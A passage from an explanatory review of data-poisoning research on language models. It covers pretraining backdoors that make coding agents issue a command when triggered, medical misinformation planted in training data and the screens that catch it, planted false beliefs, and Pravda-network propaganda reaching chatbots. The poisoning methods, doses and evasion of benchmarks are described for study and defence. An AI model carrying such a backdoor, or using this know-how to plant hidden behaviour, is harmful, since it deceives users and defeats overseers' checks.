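The lowest of these is also the lowest rate at which any finished agent produced the command. At that rate, the command appeared at least once for 14 requests in 1,000, and in about 22 of the 32,000 replies. The same model never issued it on those tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But a twentieth of the poison appeared to work better than the full 10 million tokens, which suggests chance differences between training runs are as large as the effect.

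The lowest dose was slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in a 13-billion-parameter base model. Making a finished agent take a specific action therefore seems to require much more poison than making a base model write nonsense. The failure of 250 documents is weaker evidence for this, because they averaged only about 200 tokens each, or about 50,000 in total, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used.

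The ordinary trigger did much better at 0.1%, so it might also work at lower doses, but with 2,500 documents it never worked in the two smaller finished agents. Hu and colleagues did not test it at that dose in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it had been most effective.

### Would a larger model be easier to poison?

In the main results for rule-stating poison, the average success rate rose with every increase in model size, for both triggers. Bowen and colleagues also found that larger models generally learn more from the same poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own.

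Three small models are weak evidence for that prediction. Results varied widely between runs of the same size, and the best 0.6-billion-parameter run (30.6%) beat the worst 1.7-billion-parameter run (24.4%) with the ordinary trigger. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest model had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of model size from the effect of tokens per parameter.

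Some of the paper's additional runs used a corpus suited to each model's size, with 50,000 poisoned documents that stated the rule and used the rare trigger. The 0.6-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 0.6% of requests, the 1.7-billion agent on 20.8% and the 4-billion agent on 0.8%. Each result comes from a single run, and the 20.8% may be a fluke, but the rate did not rise steadily with model size.

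Other kinds of poison may also fade faster in larger models. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean conversations, the smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted preference for a company, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This finding does not contradict the agent results, because the poison had no trigger and changed an opinion rather than an action. But it weakens the argument that larger models generally retain poison better.

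Hu and colleagues also left out the extra training on selected material that Olmo 3 and many other models now receive before post-training. Their results don't show whether this training would weaken the backdoor.

Users can partly protect themselves without knowing the trigger, which is hard to find. The agent can do no damage until it issues the command, so Hu and colleagues recommend checks at that point, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. These checks work best against a fixed, recognisable command like theirs. A coding agent that slipped a different subtle flaw into each program would be harder to catch, and the researchers leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can plant behaviour that adapts in this way.

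## False medical facts in the training data

Unlike a backdoor, a false fact can reach anyone who asks about the subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a model wrote harmful medical claims more often when articles containing medical misinformation made up 0.001% of its training text, and that standard medical tests did not reveal the change.

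The New York University team worked with the Pile, a public collection of training text from web pages and curated sources such as PubMed, the US database of medical research. They chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the 60 topics appeared in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 5,000 false articles styled as medical research on each of 30 topics, and kept the other 30 topics as controls.

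The researchers then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model had clean data, and the other six covered each of the three fields at poison rates of 0.5% and 1%. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that these rates were shares of all the training text, although TechSpot describes them as shares of the text about the medical topics. At 1%, a model trained on about 314 million tokens of misinformation. The 50,000 articles for its field came to about 30 million tokens, so it must have processed each article about ten times.

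To measure harm, the researchers had the models continue short openings, such as the name of a drug followed by "treatment" or "risks". Medical experts checked 5,400 of the resulting passages for misinformation, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*. Even at 0.5%, the poisoned models produced more harmful content than the clean one, including on topics the false articles had not targeted. One model produced the false claim that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, also treats asthma.

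These were small base models that the team trained itself. A summary by NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital system, gives the false impression that they put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

### What the 4.8% increase means

The team next tried much smaller amounts of false data, targeting only vaccines. For the best-known result, they used a larger model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens of text. They replaced one million of those tokens with 2,000 false articles, which cost US$5 to generate. Harmful content rose by "4.8 percent", according to the paper, as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*.

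The 4.8% increase could be relative or in percentage points, but the statistics suggest percentage points. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038. If the clean model's output had been harmful 7% of the time, a relative increase of 4.8% would bring that to 7.3%, and the researchers would have needed more than 30,000 passages from each model to get that p-value. Experts reviewed the passages by hand, so a sample that large is unlikely. A few hundred passages would be enough to detect a rise of 4.8 percentage points.

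The clean model's error rate is less certain. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at a poison rate of 0.001%. If that figure and the 4.8-point increase describe the same model, the clean model's rate was a little over 2%, and the poison roughly tripled it. But the study used models of two sizes, and TechSpot does not say which one its figure describes. If the clean model's rate was higher, 4.8 points would be a smaller relative increase.

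A p-value of 0.038 is also fairly weak evidence. It accounts for chance variation in the passages each model wrote, but not for differences between training runs, which were large in the experiments with command-line agents. Half of the ten openings in the vaccine test led towards risks, side effects or other harms, so neither rate measures how often a patient with an ordinary question would get a harmful answer. The comparison between models is still fair if both continued the same openings.

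A higher poison rate led to more wrong answers, but the increase was less than proportional. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were wrong at a poison rate of 0.001%, and over 10% at 0.01%.

### Why medical exams did not reveal the poison

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Three use questions from medical exams or about medical research, and the other two are the medical parts of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The design of these tests is probably the main reason the scores matched.

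Exam questions cover the whole of medicine, so few of them concern any one planted claim. The two MMLU parts have only 272 and 265 questions, so a change of one percentage point is fewer than three questions. Another benchmark, PubMedQA, supplies a research abstract with each question, and a model can find the answer there without relying on what it learned in training.

The scoring also hides small changes. On each multiple-choice question, the researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. If poison raises the probability of a false answer from 2% to 7%, the correct option can still come first, and the score stays the same. But when the model writes freely, it picks its words partly at random, so the false answer will appear more often. Small models also tend to score not far above chance on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

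Alber and colleagues also tried three common remedies on poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful content. This is a weak test of the first two remedies because base models have not learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents well, as the researchers acknowledge.

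### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Since neither benchmarks nor these remedies solved the problem, Alber and colleagues built a screen that uses a knowledge graph to check what a model writes. A knowledge graph is a database in which each fact links two concepts by a relationship, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". The graph they used contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 such facts, which its makers had extracted from PubMed by algorithm.

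GPT-4 first breaks a passage into statements of this form. A smaller model then finds the closest matching concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The screen accepts a statement as true if the graph contains the matched version, and otherwise treats it as false. An extra step handles negation, because an early version confused "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" with its opposite.

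The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages. This measure is called recall, or sensitivity: the number of harmful passages flagged, divided by the number of harmful passages in total. A screen that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%, so the researchers also reported precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, which was 80.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) ≈ 0.857, or 85.7%.

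Recall and F1 do not show how often the screen flags harmless text, but the supplement also gives the screen's accuracy, the share of all passages it classified correctly, as 78.1%. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 passages, first with the test's mixture and then with 7% harmful passages, assuming the screen's error rates stay the same.

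| | Test mixture (71% harmful) | 7% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 657 | 64 |
| Harmful, missed | 58 | 6 |
| Harmless, flagged | 161 | 525 |
| Harmless, accepted | 124 | 405 |

If 7% of passages were harmful, the screen would flag more than half of everything the model wrote, and only about one flag in nine would be correct. A hospital could use the screen to send flagged passages to a second check, but blocking every flagged answer would be impractical.

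Many of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, because the screen treats a true statement as false if the graph lacks it. The team's alternative graph, maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. New treatments will be missing from any graph until someone updates it. A relationship between two concepts also leaves out much of what matters to a patient, such as the dose or the stage of the disease. The screen cannot detect omissions either, so an answer that lists a drug's real benefits but leaves out a dangerous side effect would pass.

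The method also needs settled facts that are already in a database, and few comparable databases exist for disputed political claims. Alber regards the screen as a temporary fix and wants randomised controlled trials before hospitals use such systems on patients.

### Does the model believe the claim or only repeat it?

If a model writes that metoprolol treats asthma, it may only be repeating a phrase it picked up, or it may treat the claim as a fact and use it when suggesting a prescription. Alber and colleagues did not test which was happening. Slocum and colleagues, who studied planting false facts by fine-tuning, proposed three criteria for telling how deeply a model believes something.

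The first is generality, or whether the model uses the planted claim in related tasks that never mention it. The second is robustness, or whether the model keeps asserting the claim after it examines its own answer or someone argues against it. The third is whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembles its representations of true statements.

The researchers planted 24 false facts of varying plausibility in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually with 40,000 documents per fact. Most of the planted facts met the first two criteria. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles only slightly reduced its belief in the planted fact. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test with another model.

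Even after training, models did not consistently treat claims that contradict basic knowledge as true. A model trained to believe in a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text, so there is no simple answer to whether it believed the law.

For the third criterion, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that try to separate true from false statements using only a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most of the planted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained on a mixture of genuine and planted facts, identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were all the invented events dated after the model's knowledge cut-off and three of the five dated before it. Slocum and colleagues caution that even a successful probe does not prove that the model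 disbelieves a claim, because the probe may be detecting some other trace of the artificial documents.

Many medical falsehoods probably lie between these extremes. "Metoprolol treats asthma" sounds technical and plausible, like the researchers' false claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The model's answers in conversation usually stayed consistent with claims of that kind, though the stricter probes could still detect them.

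Training on a single falsehood can also affect unrelated knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. A similar effect may explain why the poisoned medical models made more errors on topics nobody had attacked, although neither study tested that connection.

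### True statements compete with false ones

Accurate text works against a planted falsehood, whereas nothing in clean text contradicts an invented trigger. A simple formula gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that f passages in the training data give a false answer to some question and t passages give the true one. A model that simply reproduced these proportions would give the false answer with probability

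f / (f + t).

An invented trigger has no accurate text to counter it, so the false answer's share is 100% however large the corpus is. For a fact, the amount of accurate text normally grows with the corpus. If a corpus has five false articles about the Veldon Dam's inspection and 20 accurate ones, the false answer's share is 20%. With 200 accurate articles, it would be about 2%. On this simple model, an attacker needs to supply a certain share of the text about the claim, which may be a tiny share of the whole corpus.

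In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of false passages in the training data. They continued pretraining Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on a small corpus that covered only 52 facts, such as the capital of France or the fastest animal. Some passages gave the correct answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one.

| False passages in the corpus | Planted false answers |
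|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

According to the abstract, poison rates of 50% to 100% changed over 55% of answers, but in the detailed results the share exceeds 55% only at poison rates of 90% and above. Another 25% to 35% of answers were typically ambiguous. Excluding those, roughly 7% to 14% of answers were false when a tenth of the corpus was false, and 36% to 51% when half was, which is close to what the formula predicts.

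These rates are not directly comparable with Alber and colleagues' much lower 0.001%. Churina and colleagues measured false text as a share of a corpus about the target facts alone, whereas the 0.001% in the vaccine experiment was a share of all the training data, including novels and computer code. False articles must have made up a much larger share of the text about vaccines.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to ordinary pretraining. Training on such a narrow corpus damaged the models. Their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, and after about 1,000 steps their explanations for false answers broke down into repetition. Familiar, concrete facts also shifted more than specialised ones. This conflicts with the idea that plenty of true text in the original training data protects a fact, unless the later training overwhelmed that protection.

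Training also does not necessarily favour the truth when true and false versions are equally common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability the models gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones his method could have generated. A model with no preference would score 50%.

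The largest model in this test, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule. The small shortfall from 50% came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. An attacker's articles can all repeat the same mistake, whereas honest mistakes often differ from one another. However, the models did slightly favour the truth over another false rule, which affected only the first step of a calculation. The test also used very small models that learned arithmetic, so its results may not apply to medicine.

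A model could do better than the formula predicts if it learned which pages to distrust. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that false statements cluster. In a collection of labelled news articles, two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model can therefore predict text better by tracking whether a page seems reliable. But the evidence is indirect, because an event is marked false when the article reports that it did not happen, which does not make the article wrong. Slocum and colleagues found little sign of such distrust in their experiments, where it made almost no difference whether their false documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none.

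### Is a fixed number of false articles enough?

No published experiment has kept the number of false medical articles fixed while increasing the amount of clean text around them, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish. Existing studies give some idea of how much false data has worked, but each varied something else.

| Study | What the researchers planted | Amount of poison | What they varied |
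|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | 50 false comparisons and 50 product preferences | 100 million tokens | Model size |
| Alber and colleagues, vaccine test | Misinformation about vaccines | About 1 million tokens | Poison rate |
| Slocum and colleagues | One false fact at a time, by fine-tuning | Effects emerged at 1 million to 5 million tokens | Number of documents, plausibility |

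The first study's 100 million tokens come to about a million per comparison, if a single budget was split evenly among them. On that assumption, all three amounts are around a million tokens or more per claim or topic, compared with 420,000 for gibberish. This may be a coincidence, since *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* did not look for the smallest dose that would plant a false comparison. The studies also measured success differently. The first counted a false comparison as planted if the model gave it a higher probability than the true one, which doesn't show whether the model would act on the false comparison or defend it.

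When Alber and colleagues estimated the cost of attacking a larger model, they assumed that the attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as their own model, so they calculated that the attack would take 20 times as many articles, or 40,000, at a cost of under US$100. If a fixed number of articles were enough, the original 2,000 would do, though even the cost of 40,000 is not much of an obstacle.

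Whether a fixed number of false articles remains effective as the training corpus grows may well depend on the fact. Thousands of sources describe what vaccines do, and their number grows with the web, but other false claims have hardly any true text to compete with. Slocum and colleagues found that less plausible facts needed more documents, and the events they invented, set after the model's knowledge cut-off, contradicted nothing in its training data. The names of specific drugs were among the rarest medical topics in the Pile. A false claim about a little-used drug might therefore behave more like a backdoor's trigger than like a claim about vaccines, with a fixed number of articles remaining effective, but nobody has yet compared the two.

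## The Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the false text themselves. Outside the laboratory, the best-documented suspected source of poisoned data is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In the spring of 2025, chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers in one test and 5% in another. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Nearly all the evidence concerns pages that chatbots found by searching the web rather than what they learned in training.

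Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign information campaigns, identified the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, in February 2024. *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025), an article for the German broadcaster DW, reports that the agency found at least 193 sites in the last four months of 2023. Viginum traced their administration to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin social media accounts, and do no reporting of their own. They often have names that suggest a local outlet.

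The most cited account of the network is *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. It also cited an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, that the network publishes 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year.

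### Evidence that chatbots are the intended audience

Very few people read these articles. One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster's site, RT.com, had about 14.4 million. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch between output and readership that the sites probably exist to influence AI models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming".

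More direct statements of intent come from other parts of Russia's propaganda effort. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive working as a propagandist in Moscow, told a roundtable there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents that state a similar aim of shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine and the leaders involved. Neither source shows what the Pravda network's managers intended, but together they make it likely that some Russian propagandists see chatbots as a target.

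Wanting to influence chatbots isn't evidence of success, and Dougan had a reason to boast. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A network that copies articles automatically costs little to run and produces totals that impress its funders, even if no chatbot ever uses the articles.

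### NewsGuard's audit

To measure the effect, NewsGuard's analysts chose 15 false claims that the network had spread. One was that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had used Western military aid to buy a mountain retreat once frequented by Hitler. The analysts tested each claim on ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Copilot, with three kinds of prompt, which gave 450 answers. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, and the "leading" prompt was a question worded as if the claim were true. With the "malign" prompt, the analysts tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, in some cases by including instructions for getting around its safeguards.

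The analysts counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim as fact or with only a caveat urging caution. By that standard, 33.55% of answers (151) were misinformation. Another 48.22% refuted the claim, and 18.22% did neither.

Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers did not. Some of those answers came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. In other cases, the claim may have come from a different site, the model's training, or the wording of the prompt.

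The 33% also overstates the risk to a person asking in good faith, because a third of the prompts were malign, meaning they imitated someone who wanted a false answer. Using unpublished figures that NewsGuard gave DW, Walter and Muros report wrong answers to neutral or leading prompts "in around 16% of all cases". If that means 16% of the answers to those prompts, the malign prompts must have drawn wrong answers about 69% of the time. If it means 16% of all 450 answers, the rates were 24% for neutral and leading prompts and 53% for malign ones.

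### The retest and the data-void explanation

Alyukov and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller scale on 22 April 2025, for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They used the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report and wrote three about false claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The other five concerned details so obscure that they appeared only in Pravda articles, for example about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

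Of the answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, though about a third treated the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports". How often the chatbots cited Pravda depended heavily on the type of question.

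| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details found only in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The researchers concluded that the main cause was data voids, which are topics with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate the search results. A chatbot that looks up an invented detail about a laboratory in Armenia may find only the pages that invented or copied it, whereas a search for a famous falsehood also returns newspapers and fact-checkers. The researchers argue that if the network had broadly influenced the models, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

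They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard did count answers that repeated a claim with a caution, but classed an answer as a refutation if the answer identified the claim as misinformation.

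The retest also has weaknesses. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time they were asked a question, so the 416 answers provide little more information than asking each chatbot the 13 questions once. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, so replacing one chatbot could have changed the overall rate considerably. The researchers call the study preliminary for reasons like these. It also cannot show whether the network has affected what models learn in training, because every chatbot tested was connected to a search engine.

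Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. In June 2025, before the retest appeared, McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, argued in *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) that propagandists fill such gaps on purpose. Her example was Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish fighter pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in an attack on Ukraine. Nobody had written about him before, so the false reports were initially the only ones, and several chatbots repeated them.

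Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network works this way, because it copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and does not concentrate on neglected topics. But a network that copies everything into dozens of languages will fill many data voids without targeting them. Data voids therefore account well for why a chatbot finds a Pravda page, but they don't explain why somebody put the page there.

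### How one question can give both results

One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Zelensky did not ban Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app, which was never available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots answered as if the ban were real, in many cases citing Pravda articles.

Asking "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" presupposes that he did. Newspapers also rarely report that something has not been banned, so a search for the ban will mostly find pages claiming that it happened. "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" would probably bring up similar pages, but it encourages the chatbot to assess whether the claim is true. A general question about how the war has affected social media in Ukraine would bring up coverage from many outlets, and the answer might not mention Truth Social at all. An auditor could therefore find that the same chatbot repeats false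 claims at a high or a low rate on the same day, depending on which kind of question the test uses.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested how the wording of a question affects the sources chatbots cite. Analysts asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek neutral, biased and "malicious" versions of questions on five subjects related to the war, in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. These figures are rough, since each version had only about 100 answers, and they include any answers that cited a source in order to contradict it. Only two of all the links led to the Pravda network.

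Chance also affects whether a chatbot repeats a false claim. In the summer of 2026, Russian state-aligned sites falsely claimed that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, reports in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that a version of the French company Mistral's model gave different answers when asked the same question about the village eight times. The answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact, with two kinds of cautious answer in between.

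### What the 2026 audits found

GDI built its questions around data voids. *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), by researchers at the British think tank Demos, drew its questions from a single Russian operation. By contrast, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated test at Princeton University that generated 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news reports about Ukraine.

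| Study | Source of the questions | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, 71% for Mistral Large |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation | Answers that treated its material as legitimate or endorsed its claims | 16.6% across five models |
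| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news | Answers that agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% on propaganda topics, lower on ordinary questions |

GDI's 70% overstates how often users were misled, because it includes answers like Claude's on Volnoye, which attributed the capture to Russia's defence ministry and added that no independent source confirmed it. GDI reports that when the models repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%. Multiplying these figures by the repetition rates gives about 20% of all Claude's answers on these topics and 34% of Mistral's. Those rates are still high, and they show that data voids remain a weakness in recent models.

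The Foundation to Battle Injustice, the organisation in the Demos study, poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The Demos team asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral about its claims in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for this claim, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

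All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once, although 52% of the answers rejected or debunked its claims. A further 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions. Miller (2026) calls the models "frontier" in *AI Manipulation*, but at least some were small or old. OpenAI objected that GPT-4.1 Mini had been retired and was never the model behind its public chatbot, and Mistral pointed out that its consumer product has safeguards that the tested version lacks. The study is therefore better evidence of how an app built on such a model might answer its users than of how ChatGPT does.

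Miller and colleagues also argue that the operation had prepared its material for machines. The 3,000 answers contained 437 different links to its content across a group of sites that repeat one another, so a chatbot that checks one page against another may count a single source several times. The team also found that 98% of the pages it examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weaker evidence of intent, since ordinary publishers who want to appear in search results may allow the same thing. One critic, in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots went along with leading questions about one time in six but disputes the conclusion that Russia rigged the sites for AI models.

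Greene and Shapiro's study is the best guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions. It covered five leading models and nearly 90,000 answers, and more than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it. Some models still cited Pravda sites, though far less often than reliable news outlets. The researchers attribute the higher rates in earlier work mainly to small samples. A small sample makes a result less certain, but it does not by itself make the result higher. The choice of questions can, and the researchers also criticise earlier studies for not explaining how they chose theirs. Models could also do much worse on the narrow topics that GDI tested than the study's average suggests.

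NewsGuard's recent findings are mixed. In August 2026 it published a joint test with the US broadcaster NPR, using falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In October, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. The next morning NewsGuard found that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summaries were repeating the accusation.

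The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) treats the Talarico case as a data void created by breaking news, because nobody had yet published an authoritative rebuttal. It leaves open whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. The timing rules out pretraining as the source, since the video had been released only the day before. But the sources that Google's AI summary cited did not mention the accusation, so it isn't certain that the falsehood came from a retrieved page either.

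### Why blocking a site works for search but not for training

Blocking a planted page stops a chatbot from retrieving it but does not remove a falsehood already in the model's parameters. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online influence campaigns, applies this distinction to the Pravda network in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

Even in search, blocking a site may not keep out its claims. The Pravda network keeps adding domains, and its material is also available from the outlets it copies. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other unreliable sources. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition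 and 13 in the other, too small a difference to show any effect.

An operator can also check claims instead of sources. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that adding two of the company's datasets to commercial models eliminated false answers about a set of Russian falsehoods, while ten leading chatbots gave false answers to the same prompts one time in five. NewsGuard sells this kind of data, and the result does not show how well the filters would handle falsehoods its analysts had not yet catalogued.

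To test what a model has learned in training, a tester has to switch off web search. The Institute of the Estonian Language did this with 60 models, asking 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, as The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes. Anthropic's Claude models took six of the top ten places, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), and Mistral's finished in the bottom third. Another Claude model graded the answers, which might have favoured the Claude models being tested, although disinformation experts checked the grading. A low score does not show that anyone poisoned a model, because the model may have learned the narrative from ordinary Russian news or may tend to agree with whatever a question assumes.

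DFRLab goes too far in arguing that the only fix for a falsehood learned in training is to retrain the whole model at great expense. In the backdoor experiments, fine-tuning on examples of the opposite behaviour sometimes removed most of the effect, and an operator can still screen a model's answers. But both methods require someone to know what the model has got wrong, whereas blocking a domain in search keeps out all the falsehoods on that site, including those nobody has noticed.

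Developers can do the same for a future model by leaving a site out of its training data, if they identify the site before training starts. DFRLab has already found Pravda pages in Common Crawl. Excluding every domain in the network would still leave its claims in the data wherever other sites have repeated them. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found earlier, in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (DFRLab, 2025), that some Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites as sources, and few developers would exclude Wikipedia.

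## Knowledge cut-offs and the audit of Common Crawl

In April 2026, DFRLab published a count of pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl. The archive contained 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not determine how those pages affect a model, because it tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, and the network published most of its articles after that.

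The English site is easy to crawl because its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may visit, points them to a list of the site's pages. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software also began to rate the site more highly in late 2024, when Common Crawl started saving many more of the site's pages. Even so, the site is growing faster than the archived copy.

DFRLab concludes that this material will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count alone doesn't justify that much confidence. Each monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if a single crawl held all 40,000, they would make up 0.002% of it. Filters would also remove many of them. When Graf and colleagues tested one set of filters, 28.8% of pages passed the general rules, and 47.1% of the English pages that remained passed the quality test. At those rates,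 about 5,400 of the 40,000 would be left before any duplicates were removed. A few thousand pages could still matter on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about, because they might make up much of the text on that subject in a model's training data.

DFRLab also overstates what the 250-document experiment shows, citing it as proof that so few documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models. The researchers planted gibberish rather than claims, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 31 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested. The 2,000 false articles about vaccines are a closer comparison, but they all dealt with one subject, and the model trained on them was far smaller than Llama.

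### What Llama could reproduce

DFRLab could not test the Pravda pages, so it looked for older propaganda. It used a memorisation test, giving a model the start of a known text to see whether it would reproduce the rest. This works best on a base model, because post-training changes how a chatbot responds to a fragment of text. Few developers release large base models, so DFRLab settled for one that it described as roughly two generations behind the leading systems.

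| Material | What Common Crawl had saved | What Llama 3.1 405B reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RT article about supposed US-Ukrainian biological laboratories, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost the whole text, word for word |
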